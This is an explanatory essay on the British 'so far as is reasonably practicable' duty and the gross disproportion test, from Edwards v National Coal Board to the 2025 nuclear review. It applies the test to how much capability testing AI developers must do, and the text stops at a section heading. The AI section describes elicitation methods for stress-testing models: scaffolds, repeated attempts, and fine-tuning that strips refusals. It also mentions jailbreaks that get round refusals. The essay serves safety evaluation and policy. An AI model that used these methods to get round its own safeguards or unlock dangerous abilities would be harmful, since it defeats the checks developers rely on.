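# "So far as is reasonably practicable": the gross disproportion test and how much capability testing AI developers must do

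## What does "reasonably practicable" mean, and why would it matter for testing AI?

"So far as is reasonably practicable" limits most safety duties in British workplace law. An employer must protect people from the risks its business creates, and must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost far too much for the risk it would remove. The phrase applies to both a shop with a slippery floor and a nuclear power station, and regulators have worked with it for decades. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar but newer problem. Before they release a powerful model, they test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. More testing can uncover more ability, but it takes time and costs money, and developers have not said in their safety policies when they may stop.

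### The duty and its limit

The main statute is the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work. Section 3 requires the employer to run its business so that other people whom the business may affect, such as visitors and neighbours, do not face risks to their health or safety. Both duties apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable", which lawyers shorten to SFAIRP. Without those words, an employer would have to guarantee safety whatever the cost. The person or company that owes such a duty is called the duty holder.

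The Act specifies a result and lets the duty holder choose how to achieve it. Section 2 requires employers to attend to matters such as machinery, the handling of substances, training and the state of the premises, but it does not specify the height of a guard rail or the number of training hours. Regulators call this goal-setting. In *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees safety at Britain's nuclear sites, contrasts it with prescriptive law, which might set a numerical limit on radiation dose or name a party the duty holder must consult. The 1974 Act also has some prescriptive duties. For example, employers must write down their safety policy, and the "reasonably practicable" limit does not apply to that duty.

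Engineers and regulators more often speak of reducing a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for workplace safety, treats the two phrases as interchangeable except in formal legal documents, which must use the statute's wording. *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE's guide for its new staff, explains both phrases and the basic terms. A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase. A risk is the likelihood that the hazard will cause harm, together with a measure of how bad the harm would be. The sacrifice, which is weighed against the risk, is the money, time and trouble that a precaution requires of the duty holder.

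Suppose an office has an outdoor staircase that gets wet when it rains. The water poses a real risk if forty people use the stairs every day, but almost none if they lead only to a locked roof. If forty people do use them, the employer must fit gritted strips and a handrail, because these cost little and prevent many falls. Once these are in place, a heated glass enclosure might cost £200,000 and prevent one sprained ankle every ten years (the figures are invented), so the employer may decline to build it. The employer weighs the cost of each further precaution against the risk that remains, which shrinks as precautions are added.

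The weighing favours safety. In the leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that a duty holder can decline a precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the sacrifice and the risk. HSE explains that a duty holder may therefore have to pay for a precaution even when its cost exceeds its benefit. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject such a precaution. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. HSE gives no formula for the cases in between, but says that the larger the risk, the greater the disproportion a duty holder must accept.

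ONR reduces the inquiry to two questions: what more could the duty holder do to reduce the risk, and why should it not do that? A duty holder cannot answer the second by saying it cannot afford the measure, since ONR applies the same standard to every duty holder, whatever its size or resources. ONR expects duty holders to assess only risks that are reasonably foreseeable and within their control or influence, but a foreseeable risk counts even if it has not yet hurt anybody.

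HSE also warns its staff against demanding too much. A precaution is not compulsory merely because someone can think of it. A duty holder who has done everything the law requires may still have an accident, because the only way to remove a risk entirely is to stop the activity. Under the test, a duty holder can therefore have done enough even though risk remains and further precautions exist.

### Drawing out what a model can do

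AI testing has no such end. A company might want to know whether its new language model could break into a corporate computer network. A tester describes a practice network to the model and asks it to break in. The company has trained the model to refuse harmful requests, so it declines or replies with textbook generalities. A tester who relied on this response would conclude that the model lacks the capability.

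The tester then gives the model tools to run code and search the web, along with a scaffold, which is software that feeds the result of each command back to the model so that it can choose the next one. The model, which could previously only talk about networks, can now probe one. It may find an out-of-date server and get partway through breaking into it.

The tester can then give the model more attempts. If the model succeeds on 2% of its tries, a single try will almost certainly fail. A model that succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try will succeed at least once in *n* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 87% for *p* = 0.02 and *n* = 100. The higher figure is the relevant one for an intruder who can try all night and can tell when an attempt has worked. The tester can also allow more computation on each try, so that the model reasons for longer before it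 acts.

The last technique in common use is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further. One kind removes the model's tendency to refuse requests, and another improves its performance at the task being tested. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains that developers test with fine-tuning because someone who stole the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) could fine-tune it too, as could an ordinary customer if the developer offers fine-tuning as a service.

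All of this work is called capability elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test has shown a model can do and what the model could do with better elicitation. Testers see only what the test has shown, so they learn the size of the gap only when somebody tries a better method and gets further. A successful break-in proves that the model can break in, but a failed attempt proves only that this tester didn't get it to do so with the tools and effort they used.

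These steps have no natural stopping point. A tester who has run a hundred attempts can run a thousand, combine longer reasoning with a better scaffold, or collect more data for fine-tuning. Outsiders keep trying after release, and METR points out that they may later find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the model's refusals, and so reach a capability that those refusals hid from the original testers. Fine-tuning raises a further problem, because with enough training data a tester is teaching the model a new ability rather than drawing out one it already had. What a model "could do" therefore depends on whose effort and resources we have in mind.

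Missing a capability matters because developers tie their safeguards to test results. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines levels of dangerous capability, and the company deems a model acceptable for further development and release if its assessment finds that the model has reached none of them. If testing stops too early, a developer can therefore release a dangerous model with no special protection. Results that point to danger matter as much. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal evaluations, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. OpenAI requires safeguards for models in that category even during development, whether or not it plans to release them.

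### What developers promise

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models, and METR found a commitment on capability elicitation in seven of them. Several of these commitments base testing on what a likely attacker could do. Microsoft promised to scale its elicitation resources to those available to the attackers it has in mind. Meta promised to prepare the model for testing with the tools and scaffolds that an attacker might use, and said it may also consider what an attacker could afford. Amazon aimed higher, for "maximal capability evaluations" that would find the "outer bounds" of what its models can do.

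OpenAI's testing standard refers to both an attacker and the state of the art. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, as METR quotes it, evaluations should approximate everything the adversary in OpenAI's threat model could extract, using the model's highest settings, a version that hardly ever refuses, and the best scaffolds available. That framework dates from April 2025 and remains in force beside OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. In the newer document, OpenAI says it treats any one-time elicitation as a "lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. It therefore adds safety margins, and it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not show that the model was under it. OpenAI is candid about the elicitation gap, but this approach leaves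 open how much work it must do before it settles on the lower bound.

Google DeepMind promises less in its current version, from April 2026. It says it will "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" (inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering). It also concedes that others may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than it puts into assessing risk, and concludes that its evaluations need to be conservative. It makes an exception for the ability to automate AI research, where it does not expect other groups to try significantly harder than it does.

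Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a figure of 1% of computing power for elicitation. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company replaced that figure in October 2024 with a general requirement to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries, because specific methods go out of date as research moves on. In the same month, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step, but it judged the risk of having substantially underestimated its models to be low. It also lengthened the interval between rounds of evaluation from three months to six so that testers would not have to rush their elicitation. The company rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In the July 2026 version, the word "elicitation" appears only in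 the changelog, and the company undertakes to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations.

The 1% figure set a stopping point, but a poor one, since it would have required the same share for a harmless model as for a dangerous one. The attacker standard is better because it ties the amount of testing to a threat. A developer could stop once it had tried as hard as a realistic intruder would. But at present the developer decides which intruder to assume, with what budget and over how many months. The standard also doesn't account for cost, so it could exclude a cheap test that is well worth running because it goes slightly beyond the imagined intruder's means, or require a very expensive one that isn't worth running. A developer could satisfy "appropriate" or "significant" with a week of work or with a year.

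"Reasonably practicable" is a vague phrase, as these promises are, and HSE admits that applying it takes judgement. But unlike the promises, the British legal test specifies a comparison, between the sacrifice and the risk it would remove, and requires whoever wants to stop to justify stopping. Could an AI developer use this test, which courts and regulators worked out for coal mines and reactors, to decide when it may stop testing for capabilities?

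Applying gross disproportion to the testing of AI models is an analogy, and no known court decision has applied it that way. Parts of the analogy fit well: the developer would be the duty holder, its sacrifice would be computing time, skilled staff and a later release date, and the risk would be the harm an undiscovered capability might cause. Other parts fit less well. A timber prop makes a mine safer as soon as it is in place, whereas another round of elicitation makes people safer only if the developer acts differently because of what it finds. The mine owner also knows that roofs fall, but the developer would have to weigh the sacrifice involved in a test against a risk whose size the test is meant to reveal.

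## What did Edwards v National Coal Board and the cases after it decide?

The gross disproportion test comes from a damages claim over a death in a coal mine. Mr Edwards was a timberman, a miner who put up wooden supports. He was walking along an underground road when a large part of its side wall fell on him and killed him. Inside the wall was a "glassy slant", a mass of hard, slippery material that does not bind to the rock beside it. It was a fossilised tree, and there was no sign of it on the surface.

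### Why the Coal Board lost

Section 49 of the Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. The section itself made no exception for cost or difficulty, but section 102(8) excused an owner that could prove it had not been reasonably practicable to avoid or prevent the breach. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)*, a case summary by a legal advice organisation, describes the two sections together as creating an absolute duty, with this as the only defence to civil liability.

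The road was only 400 yards long, and its owners had already secured the sides along about half of it. The claimant said they should have timbered the rest. The National Coal Board, which had taken over the country's mines less than a year before the accident, replied that it had had no sign of the defect (Gilles 2002, *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing*, drawing on the law report). It argued that if the law required it to support this stretch, it would have to support every road in every mine, including the safe ones, in case one had a flaw that nobody could find. The claimant answered that cost was irrelevant, because section 102(8) protected owners from liability for accidents they could not have prevented, and a Board that left a wall unsupported to save money could not rely on it.

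The trial judge sided with the Board. He found that inspection could not have detected the slant and that nobody had a special reason to timber this road rather than another. The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed him, but it did not accept the claimant's argument either. All three judges agreed that disproportionate cost could be a defence. The Board failed to prove that defence because it offered no evidence of what timbering this road would have cost. Lord Justice Tucker suggested that it might also have won by showing that it had a plan to secure all its roads in order of priority and could not yet have reached this pit, but it had offered no evidence of that either. According to CASCAIDr, the Board's officials had never considered whether to support this road, although more than half of the existing roads already had supports.

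The Board's argument relied on the cost of timbering "every road in every mine". As the claimant's lawyers argued, a court that counted the cost across the mines must also count all the miners who would be safer. Suppose that timbering one road costs £1,000 and removes a 1 in 2,000 chance of a death (the figures are invented). Timbering a thousand such roads costs £1 million and prevents half a death on average. Either way, preventing one death costs £2 million. Considering all the roads instead of one changes the answer only if some roads are more dangerous, or cheaper to support, than others.

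The judges disagreed on that choice. Lord Justice Singleton considered only the road where Edwards died. Lord Justice Tucker looked mainly at that road but gave some weight to the owner's obligations as a whole. Lord Justice Asquith found the evidence insufficient on either basis. HSE now tells its inspectors to expect a duty holder to assess risk across the whole system, and then to check whether a measure that costs too much to apply everywhere is still reasonably practicable in places where the risk is high or the cost is low.

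### The parts of Asquith's test

Later courts and regulators have mostly quoted Asquith. He built on *Coltness Iron v Sharp*, a House of Lords case reported in 1938, in which a mineworker put his hand into machinery that an engineer was testing with the guard off. Lord Atkin thought the employer had a defence, because the danger lasted only minutes and the "time, trouble and expense" of any other protection was "so disproportionate". The trial judge had disagreed, because a couple of trestles or planks would have kept people away. Gilles observes that Atkin was struck by how small the risk was, and the trial judge by how small the cost was. Atkin did not put a figure on the cost, nor did the trial judge put one on the risk.

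Asquith turned Atkin's remark into something closer to a procedure. "Reasonably practicable", he said, was narrower than "physically possible", and implied that "a computation must be made by the owner". This means estimating two quantities and comparing them in a way somebody else can later check, though the estimates need not be precise. The computation falls to the owner, who runs the mine and can find out what supports would cost. The court decides afterwards whether the result justified leaving the precaution out. An owner who has never thought about the question is badly placed at trial, as the Board was, although the judges still looked for evidence that might have justified leaving the wall unsupported.

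The owner must make the computation "at a point of time anterior to the accident". After a fall, everyone knows which wall was weak, and a few props in that spot look cheap. Beforehand, the owner has miles of wall and does not know where the flaw is. The rule therefore protects owners from being judged with hindsight. But it does not excuse them just because a wall has stood for years, since the facts available may still show that it is dangerous. Gilles takes those facts to include what the owner should have known as well as what it did know.

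The "quantum of risk" that the owner places on one scale includes the severity of the harm as well as its likelihood, as *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* later established. A few months after *Edwards*, Asquith and two colleagues held in *Paris* that an employer owed a one-eyed mechanic no more care than a two-eyed one, because his disability made an injury more serious but no more likely. All five judges in the House of Lords rejected that reasoning, though they split three to two on whether the employer should have supplied goggles. *Paris* was a claim in ordinary negligence, the general law of carelessness, but the principle that a risk of blindness weighs more than an equal chance of a scratch carries over easily to the *Edwards* test.

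HSE weighs the risk against the sacrifice, which includes the cost of installing, running and maintaining a measure and any output lost because of it, such as when a new guard slows a machine. HSE also counts losses from stopping work to install the measure, but expects the duty holder to keep them down, for instance by waiting for planned maintenance. HSE subtracts any benefit the duty holder gains from the measure.

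In the law report, as both Gilles and HSE quote it, Asquith said the owner succeeds by showing a "gross disproportion" between the risk and the sacrifice, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".

However, only Asquith used the word "gross". Tucker said only that cost carries less weight as the risk grows, and Singleton took Atkin's words, which do not include "gross", as a useful guide. Elliott and Appleby, two lawyers who think the gross disproportion test is too strict, rightly add that the court never had to apply it, because the evidence of risk and cost was missing. The Board would have lost under plain disproportion too, so *Edwards* is the source of the test's wording but not an example of the word "gross" changing the outcome.

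### Marshall v Gotham: a hidden weakness that the employer could leave alone

Five years later the House of Lords heard a similar case in which the employer had evidence. A piece of the marl roof of a gypsum mine had fallen and killed a miner. The official report, ICLR's *Marshall Appellant; and Gotham Co. Ld. Respondents* (1954), records that the mine's regulations required a secure roof "so far as may be reasonably practicable". The company looked for visible faults, tapped the roof with a long-handled hammer and brought down any part that sounded loose. This normally worked well, but it failed here because of "slickenside", a break in the rock so tight that it left no gap and did not change the sound. Nobody knew of any way to find slickenside before the rock fell.

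The claimant conceded that timbering the roof was not reasonably practicable, because the expense would have closed the mine. But after the accident the company began using hydraulic props near the spot and leaving the roof unmined where it seemed thin. The trial judge held that it should have used the props before the accident. The Court of Appeal disagreed because the company could not reasonably have foreseen the fall. Lord Justice Jenkins gave the example of an owner whose roof the best mining engineers in the country had declared secure. He thought it would be absurd to find that owner in breach for not adding supports that everyone believed to be useless.

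Four of the five Law Lords reached the same result by weighing the precautions. Lord Reid accepted that slickenside was a known danger, but the company had no more reason to expect it at this spot than anywhere else, so a duty to prop here would have meant a duty to prop throughout the mine. He rejected that duty because the danger was very rare, and the props would have been a considerable though not prohibitive expense, would have given nothing like complete protection, and might have made the miners feel safer than they were. Lord Oaksey noted that the danger had not occurred for twenty years. Lord Tucker, who had sat in *Edwards*, also thought the risk very remote and the props elaborate and unreliable.

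The company did not have to show that the props would have ruined it. Lord Reid's point about incomplete protection also makes the comparison more exact, because only the risk that a precaution would remove counts. If props would have prevented only one fall in five, the owner could weigh only a fifth of the danger against their cost.

The Lords put the test in several ways. Oaksey used Atkin's word, "disproportionate". Reid said he agreed with Asquith, but his own version was that a practicable precaution "must be taken, unless in all the circumstances that would be unreasonable". None of them used the phrase "gross disproportion". That omission later became part of a dispute over whether the phrase is still good law, which the Supreme Court considered in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011). Lord Keith agreed that the company should win because the fall was unforeseeable, but he could not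 accept that an employer's liability should depend solely on the proportion between risk and sacrifice.

### Who has to prove it

The employer lost *Edwards* because it bore the onus, the last part of Asquith's test, and there was no evidence of what the precaution would have cost. In 1953 Asquith, by then a Law Lord, heard *Latimer v AEC*, in which the onus fell on the worker. A storm had flooded a factory and left an oily film on the floor. The employer spread some three tons of sawdust before running out, and a night-shift worker slipped and crushed his ankle. He sued in negligence, where the claimant must prove what a careful employer would have done. The trial judge held that this employer should have closed the works, but the House of Lords disagreed. Asquith found the risk small and the evidence about the burden of closing "non-existent", and this lack of evidence counted against the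 worker because he had to prove the case.

Section 40 of the 1974 Act follows *Edwards* on this point and applies the rule to criminal trials. The accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did, as the law firm CMS explains in *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*. This is in tension with the presumption of innocence, so in one ruling the Crown Court read the section as requiring only enough evidence to raise the issue, which the prosecution would then have to disprove, according to CMS's *Health and safety prosecutions*. The Court of Appeal restored the full burden in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002). The employer must show on the balance of probabilities that it could not reasonably have done more, and it fails if the jury finds the evidence evenly balanced.

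*R v Chargot* (2008) settled how much the prosecution must prove before that burden falls on the employer. According to Horlock and Snarr's *Proving it in reverse*, Shaun Riley was fatally injured on 10 January 2003 while driving a dumper truck for Chargot Limited. Investigators never established the exact cause. They did find that Riley had not been wearing a seat belt, that he had received no training and that nobody had carried out a risk assessment, according to CMS's *R v Chargot*. Juries convicted his employer, the principal contractor and a director. The defendants appealed, arguing that the prosecution should have had to identify and prove particular breaches of duty.

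The House of Lords unanimously rejected this. *Chargot Limited*, a summary by the barristers' chambers 9SJS, sets out Lord Hope's reasoning that sections 2 and 3 require a result. He limited these duties to material risks that any reasonable person would appreciate and guard against. Once the prosecution proves that the employer has not achieved the required result, section 40 passes the burden to the employer. The prosecution must give fair notice of its case, but it does not have to name the precaution that would have saved Riley. The employer has to show that no further reasonably practicable precaution was available, which is hard to do without a record of the options it considered and why it rejected them.

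### The European challenge

In 2005 the European Commission challenged the British limit on the duty at the European Court of Justice. The 1989 Framework Directive on health and safety required employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work". It had no "reasonably practicable" clause, and it let member states relax employers' responsibility only for events such as unforeseeable circumstances beyond the employer's control. *Being reasonable* (McDonald, 2007) explains that the Commission asked for strict liability, under which an employer is liable for harm even if it was not at fault. Britain replied that its employers could escape liability only by showing gross disproportion.

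The Court dismissed the case on 14 June 2007. It held that the directive stated a general duty of safety but specified no form of liability, so it did not require liability without fault. The Commission had also failed to show how the British defence fell short of the directive, according to *Commission v United Kingdom (Social Policy)*, a digest of the ruling. The same day, in *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), HSE announced that the Court had upheld a key element of British law. The clause survived, but the Court had only rejected one argument against it and had not endorsed weighing safety against cost.

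The Court's adviser, Advocate General Mengozzi, thought that weighing unlawful. He agreed that the Commission should lose, because the directive did not demand strict liability, but he believed the directive allowed an employer to omit a precaution only if the precaution was not technically feasible. He accepted Britain's point that the weighing would rarely favour the employer, but still thought it impermissible because the European rules put the worker's protection ahead of the employer's finances. The research institute of Europe's trade unions, ETUI-REHS, had made a similar complaint before the judgment. In *"Reasonably practicable" clause flouts the framework directive*, it objected that Britain had put a cost-benefit calculation between what was physically possible and what the law required. That accurately describes what Asquith did. McDonald expected a new complaint along Mengozzi's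 lines to succeed, but Britain has since left the European Union.

### What the judges did not have to decide

No court has said how large a disproportion must be before it is gross. HSE tells its staff that the courts have given little guidance on reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and that no authoritative case has considered HSE's view that a larger risk calls for a greater disproportion. Regulators have proposed disproportion factors, but those figures do not come from a judgment.

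The early cases also contain very little about investigation. The disputes in *Edwards* and *Marshall* were about timber and props. The House of Lords came closest to the subject in these years in *General Cleaning Contractors v Christmas* (1952), a negligence claim by a window cleaner who fell when a loose sash closed on his fingers. Lord Reid held that the employer should have taken precautions, since a simple test would have shown whether the sash was loose and the cleaner could then have wedged it open. The test took so little effort, and the remedy was so obvious, that the court did not need to decide how much testing would have been too much.

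The trial judge in *Edwards* found that inspection could not have detected the glassy slant, and the company in *Marshall* had no known way to find slickenside. Neither court therefore had to decide how much a mine owner must spend looking for a danger that a more thorough search might reveal.

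## Is gross disproportion still the law?

Regulators still apply the gross disproportion test, and the British government still describes it as the law. But in 2011 a Supreme Court judge wrote that the statute gives no basis for it, and in November 2025 an official review recommended replacing it. By early December 2026, neither the courts nor Parliament appeared to have settled the matter.

### Noise in the knitting factories

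Stephanie Baker worked in a Nottinghamshire factory from 1971 to 1989, and the noise damaged her hearing. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* puts the noise at between 85 and 90 decibels, averaged over the working day. The decibel scale is logarithmic, so noise at 90 decibels carries about three times as much sound energy as noise at 85. Her claim was one of seven test cases against four textile employers, according to Cetnik and Keen (2011), in *Back to the future?*

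The UK Supreme Court's *Baker (Respondent) v Quantum Clothing Group Limited (Appellants) and others* (2011) concerned hearing loss that workers had suffered before stricter regulations took effect on 1 January 1990. The employers had followed a 1972 government code of practice, which gave 90 decibels as the limit.

The workers sued in negligence and under section 29 of the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to make and keep every workplace safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". The trial judge held that section 29 required employers to meet only the general standard they ought reasonably to have adopted. The Court of Appeal unanimously disagreed and found the employers liable. On 13 April 2011 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by three votes to two and largely restored the trial judge's ruling.

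The case turned mainly on the word "safe". The majority, Lord Mance, Lord Dyson and Lord Saville, held that a court should judge safety by the general knowledge and standards of the time, and that the worker had to prove the workplace unsafe by that measure. An ordinary employer that kept within the 1972 code could therefore defend its factory as safe, even though the noise was harming people. To reach this result, the majority overruled *Larner v British Steel*, which O'Leary, in *Loud & clear?*, describes as the long-standing authority on section 29. Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke dissented.

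### Does Lord Mance's remark bind other courts?

Lord Mance also commented on the words "reasonably practicable" in section 29. In paragraph 84 he called the gross disproportion test an "unjustified gloss" on the statute, which required the employer "simply to show that he did all that was reasonably practicable". A gloss is an explanation that a judge adds to the words of a statute, and Lord Mance objected that this one made the employer's task harder than Parliament had. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, attributes the remark to "the Court", but Lord Mance introduced it with the words "in my view".

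A Supreme Court decision binds lower courts only on the points of law that the result depended on. The majority held that safety is judged by the standards of the time. An employer whose factory met those standards needed no defence, so it could win without any ruling on what "reasonably practicable" means. Lord Mance's remark therefore looks like a comment in passing, which later courts may follow but do not have to, and this would be so even if all five judges had agreed with him. To argue that the remark binds, a lawyer would have to present it as a second, independent reason for rejecting the claims.

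Lawyers disagree about whether the remark is binding. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the official review led by the economist John Fingleton, reports both views without choosing between them (Fingleton, 2025). The better view is that the remark is not binding, although a lower court would hesitate to ignore what a Supreme Court judge had said about a phrase that the 1974 Act also uses.

The gross disproportion test has a similar weakness, since the court in *Edwards* did not need the word "gross" to reach its decision either. Neither case shows how a court would treat a precaution that costs somewhat more than it is worth.

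Regulators have carried on as before. HSE still teaches its staff the gross disproportion test. According to Fingleton, ONR expects the disproportion to be very high when a nuclear plant falls short of most of its basic safety levels. If a company relied on Lord Mance's remark to reject a precaution and its regulator prosecuted, the company would bear the burden of proof and would also have to persuade the court that the regulator had the wrong test.

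### A precaution on which the tests disagree

Suppose a chemical plant could fit an extra shut-off valve for £500,000. Without it, there is a 10% chance that a leak will kill one worker during the plant's remaining life, and the valve would remove that chance. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the valve is worth 10% of that, or £200,000 (the figures are invented).

Under plain proportionality, taken here to mean comparing cost and benefit pound for pound, the company may decline the valve. Under gross disproportion it first multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor. If *C* is the cost of the precaution, *p* the reduction in the chance of a death, *V* the value of preventing one and *k* the factor, the company must act when

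*C* ≤ *k* × *p* × *V*.

The right-hand side is £600,000 with a factor of 3, so the company must fit the valve, but only £400,000 with a factor of 2, so the company may refuse. The law does not specify which factor to use.

Both tests would require a £150,000 valve, and neither would require a £10 million valve unless the factor were 50 or more. The choice of test therefore matters only for precautions that cost more than they are worth, but not vastly more.

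In the nuclear industry, the factor depends on how dangerous the plant already is. Fingleton reports that in practice it is 10 for a plant that only just meets ONR's basic safety level, and falls to 1 at the much lower level of risk where ONR's inspectors stop pressing for improvements. The company would have to buy the valve at any price up to £2 million if the factor were 10, while the two tests give the same result if it is 1.

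### Recommendation 8

The Prime Minister announced Fingleton's taskforce in February 2025 and asked it how to build nuclear projects faster and more cheaply without making them less safe. The taskforce found the case law on gross disproportion inconsistent, because Lord Mance had rejected the phrase and some earlier judgments required it. Fingleton wanted companies to use cost-benefit analysis more widely, which is hard when nobody can say how far costs may exceed benefits.

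Recommendation 8 would replace the test through secondary legislation, meaning rules that ministers make under an existing Act. The question would be whether a precaution is proportionate, in view of six factors:

- the nature of the hazard
- how likely it is to occur
- how severe the harm could be, and how many people it might foreseeably affect
- the cost, time and difficulty of the precaution
- any relevant policy guidance from the Secretary of State or the regulator
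- whether the precaution might prevent a desirable activity, either altogether or in part.

The first four factors are close to what Asquith weighed in 1949, without the word "gross". The other two would change more. The guidance factor would let a minister or regulator shift the balance without returning to Parliament. The last factor would count losses to the public as well as to the duty holder. If fitting the valve meant that a power station opened a year late, the company could point to the electricity the country would go without. A precaution could then fail the new test even though its benefit exceeded its cost to the company.

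The recommendation lists six factors without specifying how much weight each carries, so two inspectors could agree on every fact about the valve and still disagree about whether the company must fit it. If the aim is clarity, the list is a modest improvement at best, and a published disproportion factor would help more.

### What the government promised and what has happened since

The government replied on 13 March 2026. Three days later, in the statement *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), the energy minister, Michael Shanks, told Parliament that the government accepted the review's description of nuclear regulation as slow and overly cautious. The government had already accepted all 47 recommendations in principle, but its commitment on Recommendation 8 differed from what the taskforce had asked for.

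Fingleton wanted to drop gross disproportion. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, so that nuclear employers could more easily tell what it means. It also promised that any change would maintain protection for workers and the public. A definition that keeps this promise could set a number or a procedure, but it could hardly reduce the factor to 1 for the most dangerous plants. The government planned to consult by summer 2026 and finalise any changes before the end of the year.

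Whoever drafts the definition will need to word it more carefully than the government did in its response. The government said employers must act if the benefit of a measure is not "grossly disproportionate" to its cost, whereas Asquith asked whether the cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Read literally, the government's version would excuse employers from taking the precautions that offer the best value.

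The government announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill in the King's Speech of May 2026. In *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), the barristers' chambers 39 Essex noted that the speech gave very little detail about the Bill's contents, and thought the Bill might have to amend the 1974 Act, or create a new power to do so, before ministers could safely redefine the test. It also warned that Recommendation 8 could affect every high-hazard industry under the Act, since the operators of chemical works and offshore platforms owe duties in the same words. The government has promised a narrower change that applies only to nuclear employers, which would avoid that problem but could make the same phrase mean different things for nuclear and other employers.

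The consultation on the definition does not appear to have opened by early December 2026, so the end-of-year target is unrealistic. ONR's consultation between July and September covered the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future* (2026). ONR can revise those principles itself, but not the statutory duty.

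Other parts of the programme are late too. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations and said some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days overdue. Bradstock (2026), in *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*, makes the stronger claim that the same ten were "implemented". The government's deadline for the whole programme is still the end of 2027.

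### Should "gross" go?

Cost is the main argument for change. Fingleton calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and blames regulation for much of this. In one of his examples, a reactor's designers added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. Money spent like this could do more good elsewhere. The £500,000 valve prevents a tenth of a death on average, but the same sum would prevent a quarter of a death if spent on precautions that cost £2 million per death prevented. This argument is sound for a government dividing up a safety budget but weaker for a private company, which may keep the money it saves.

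The filters are also poor evidence against the gross disproportion test. A company that pays a great deal for a negligible gain in safety has gone beyond what the test requires. In another of Fingleton's examples, an inspector's proposals for the same reactor included a ramp that needed a 230-metre structure. Fingleton describes the proposals as "grossly disproportionate", and the regulator eventually accepted the original design. In both cases, people failed to apply the existing test properly. Fingleton says this happens because companies find it easier to add a safety measure than to argue with the regulator, and because few of them put figures on their costs. Better guidance and more cost-benefit analysis could address both problems without removing "gross" from the test.

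The factors that Fingleton reports further weaken the case for dropping "gross". If the nuclear industry already uses a factor of 1 where risks are very low, the change would save nothing there. The savings would come from the plants with the highest risks, where the extra protection matters most.

Fingleton adds that gross disproportion "is not used internationally" and that Britain is an outlier. That may be true of nuclear regulation, but it is wrong about safety law in general. Australia's Work Health and Safety Act 2011 requires duty holders to consider whether the cost of a precaution is "grossly disproportionate to the risk", and New Zealand passed a similar provision in 2015. Both Acts put the phrase at the end of a list of factors, so a legislature can adopt such a list and still keep the word "gross".

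The United States is considering a bigger change. American nuclear operators must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", which means as far below the legal limits as is practical. In May 2025 the President ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider this principle, and in July 2026 the Commission proposed to drop it. Without such a duty, an operator that met the dose limit would not have to consider whether it could cheaply reduce doses further. Recommendation 8 would still require operators to consider further reductions, and would change only how much they must spend before they may stop.

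Critics of the British reforms doubt that they are as harmless as ministers say. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the government's deregulation drive rests on assumption and plays down safety risks. They criticise the whole programme rather than this test in particular, but the test is a good example of what could be lost. The company that pays for a precaution also estimates the risk, while other people suffer the harm if the estimate is too low. A disproportion factor partly corrects for this. If the true chance of a fatal leak were 30% instead of the estimated 10%, the valve would be worth £600,000, and a company that weighed cost and benefit equally would have been wrong to refuse it. A factor of 3 would have led the company to buy the valve despite its bad estimate. But no factor helps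 if the company has put the risk at zero because it never looked for it.

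## How do nuclear and offshore regulators decide that enough has been done?

Inspectors have to decide whether a reactor may start up, or an oil platform may keep producing, before anything has gone wrong, so they cannot wait for a court to say how large a disproportion is gross. British regulators first consider the size of the risk. The larger it is, the more they demand of the company. They then expect the company to list the further precautions it could take and to justify each one it rejects. A cost-benefit analysis can support that justification but is not enough on its own.

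### Three bands of risk

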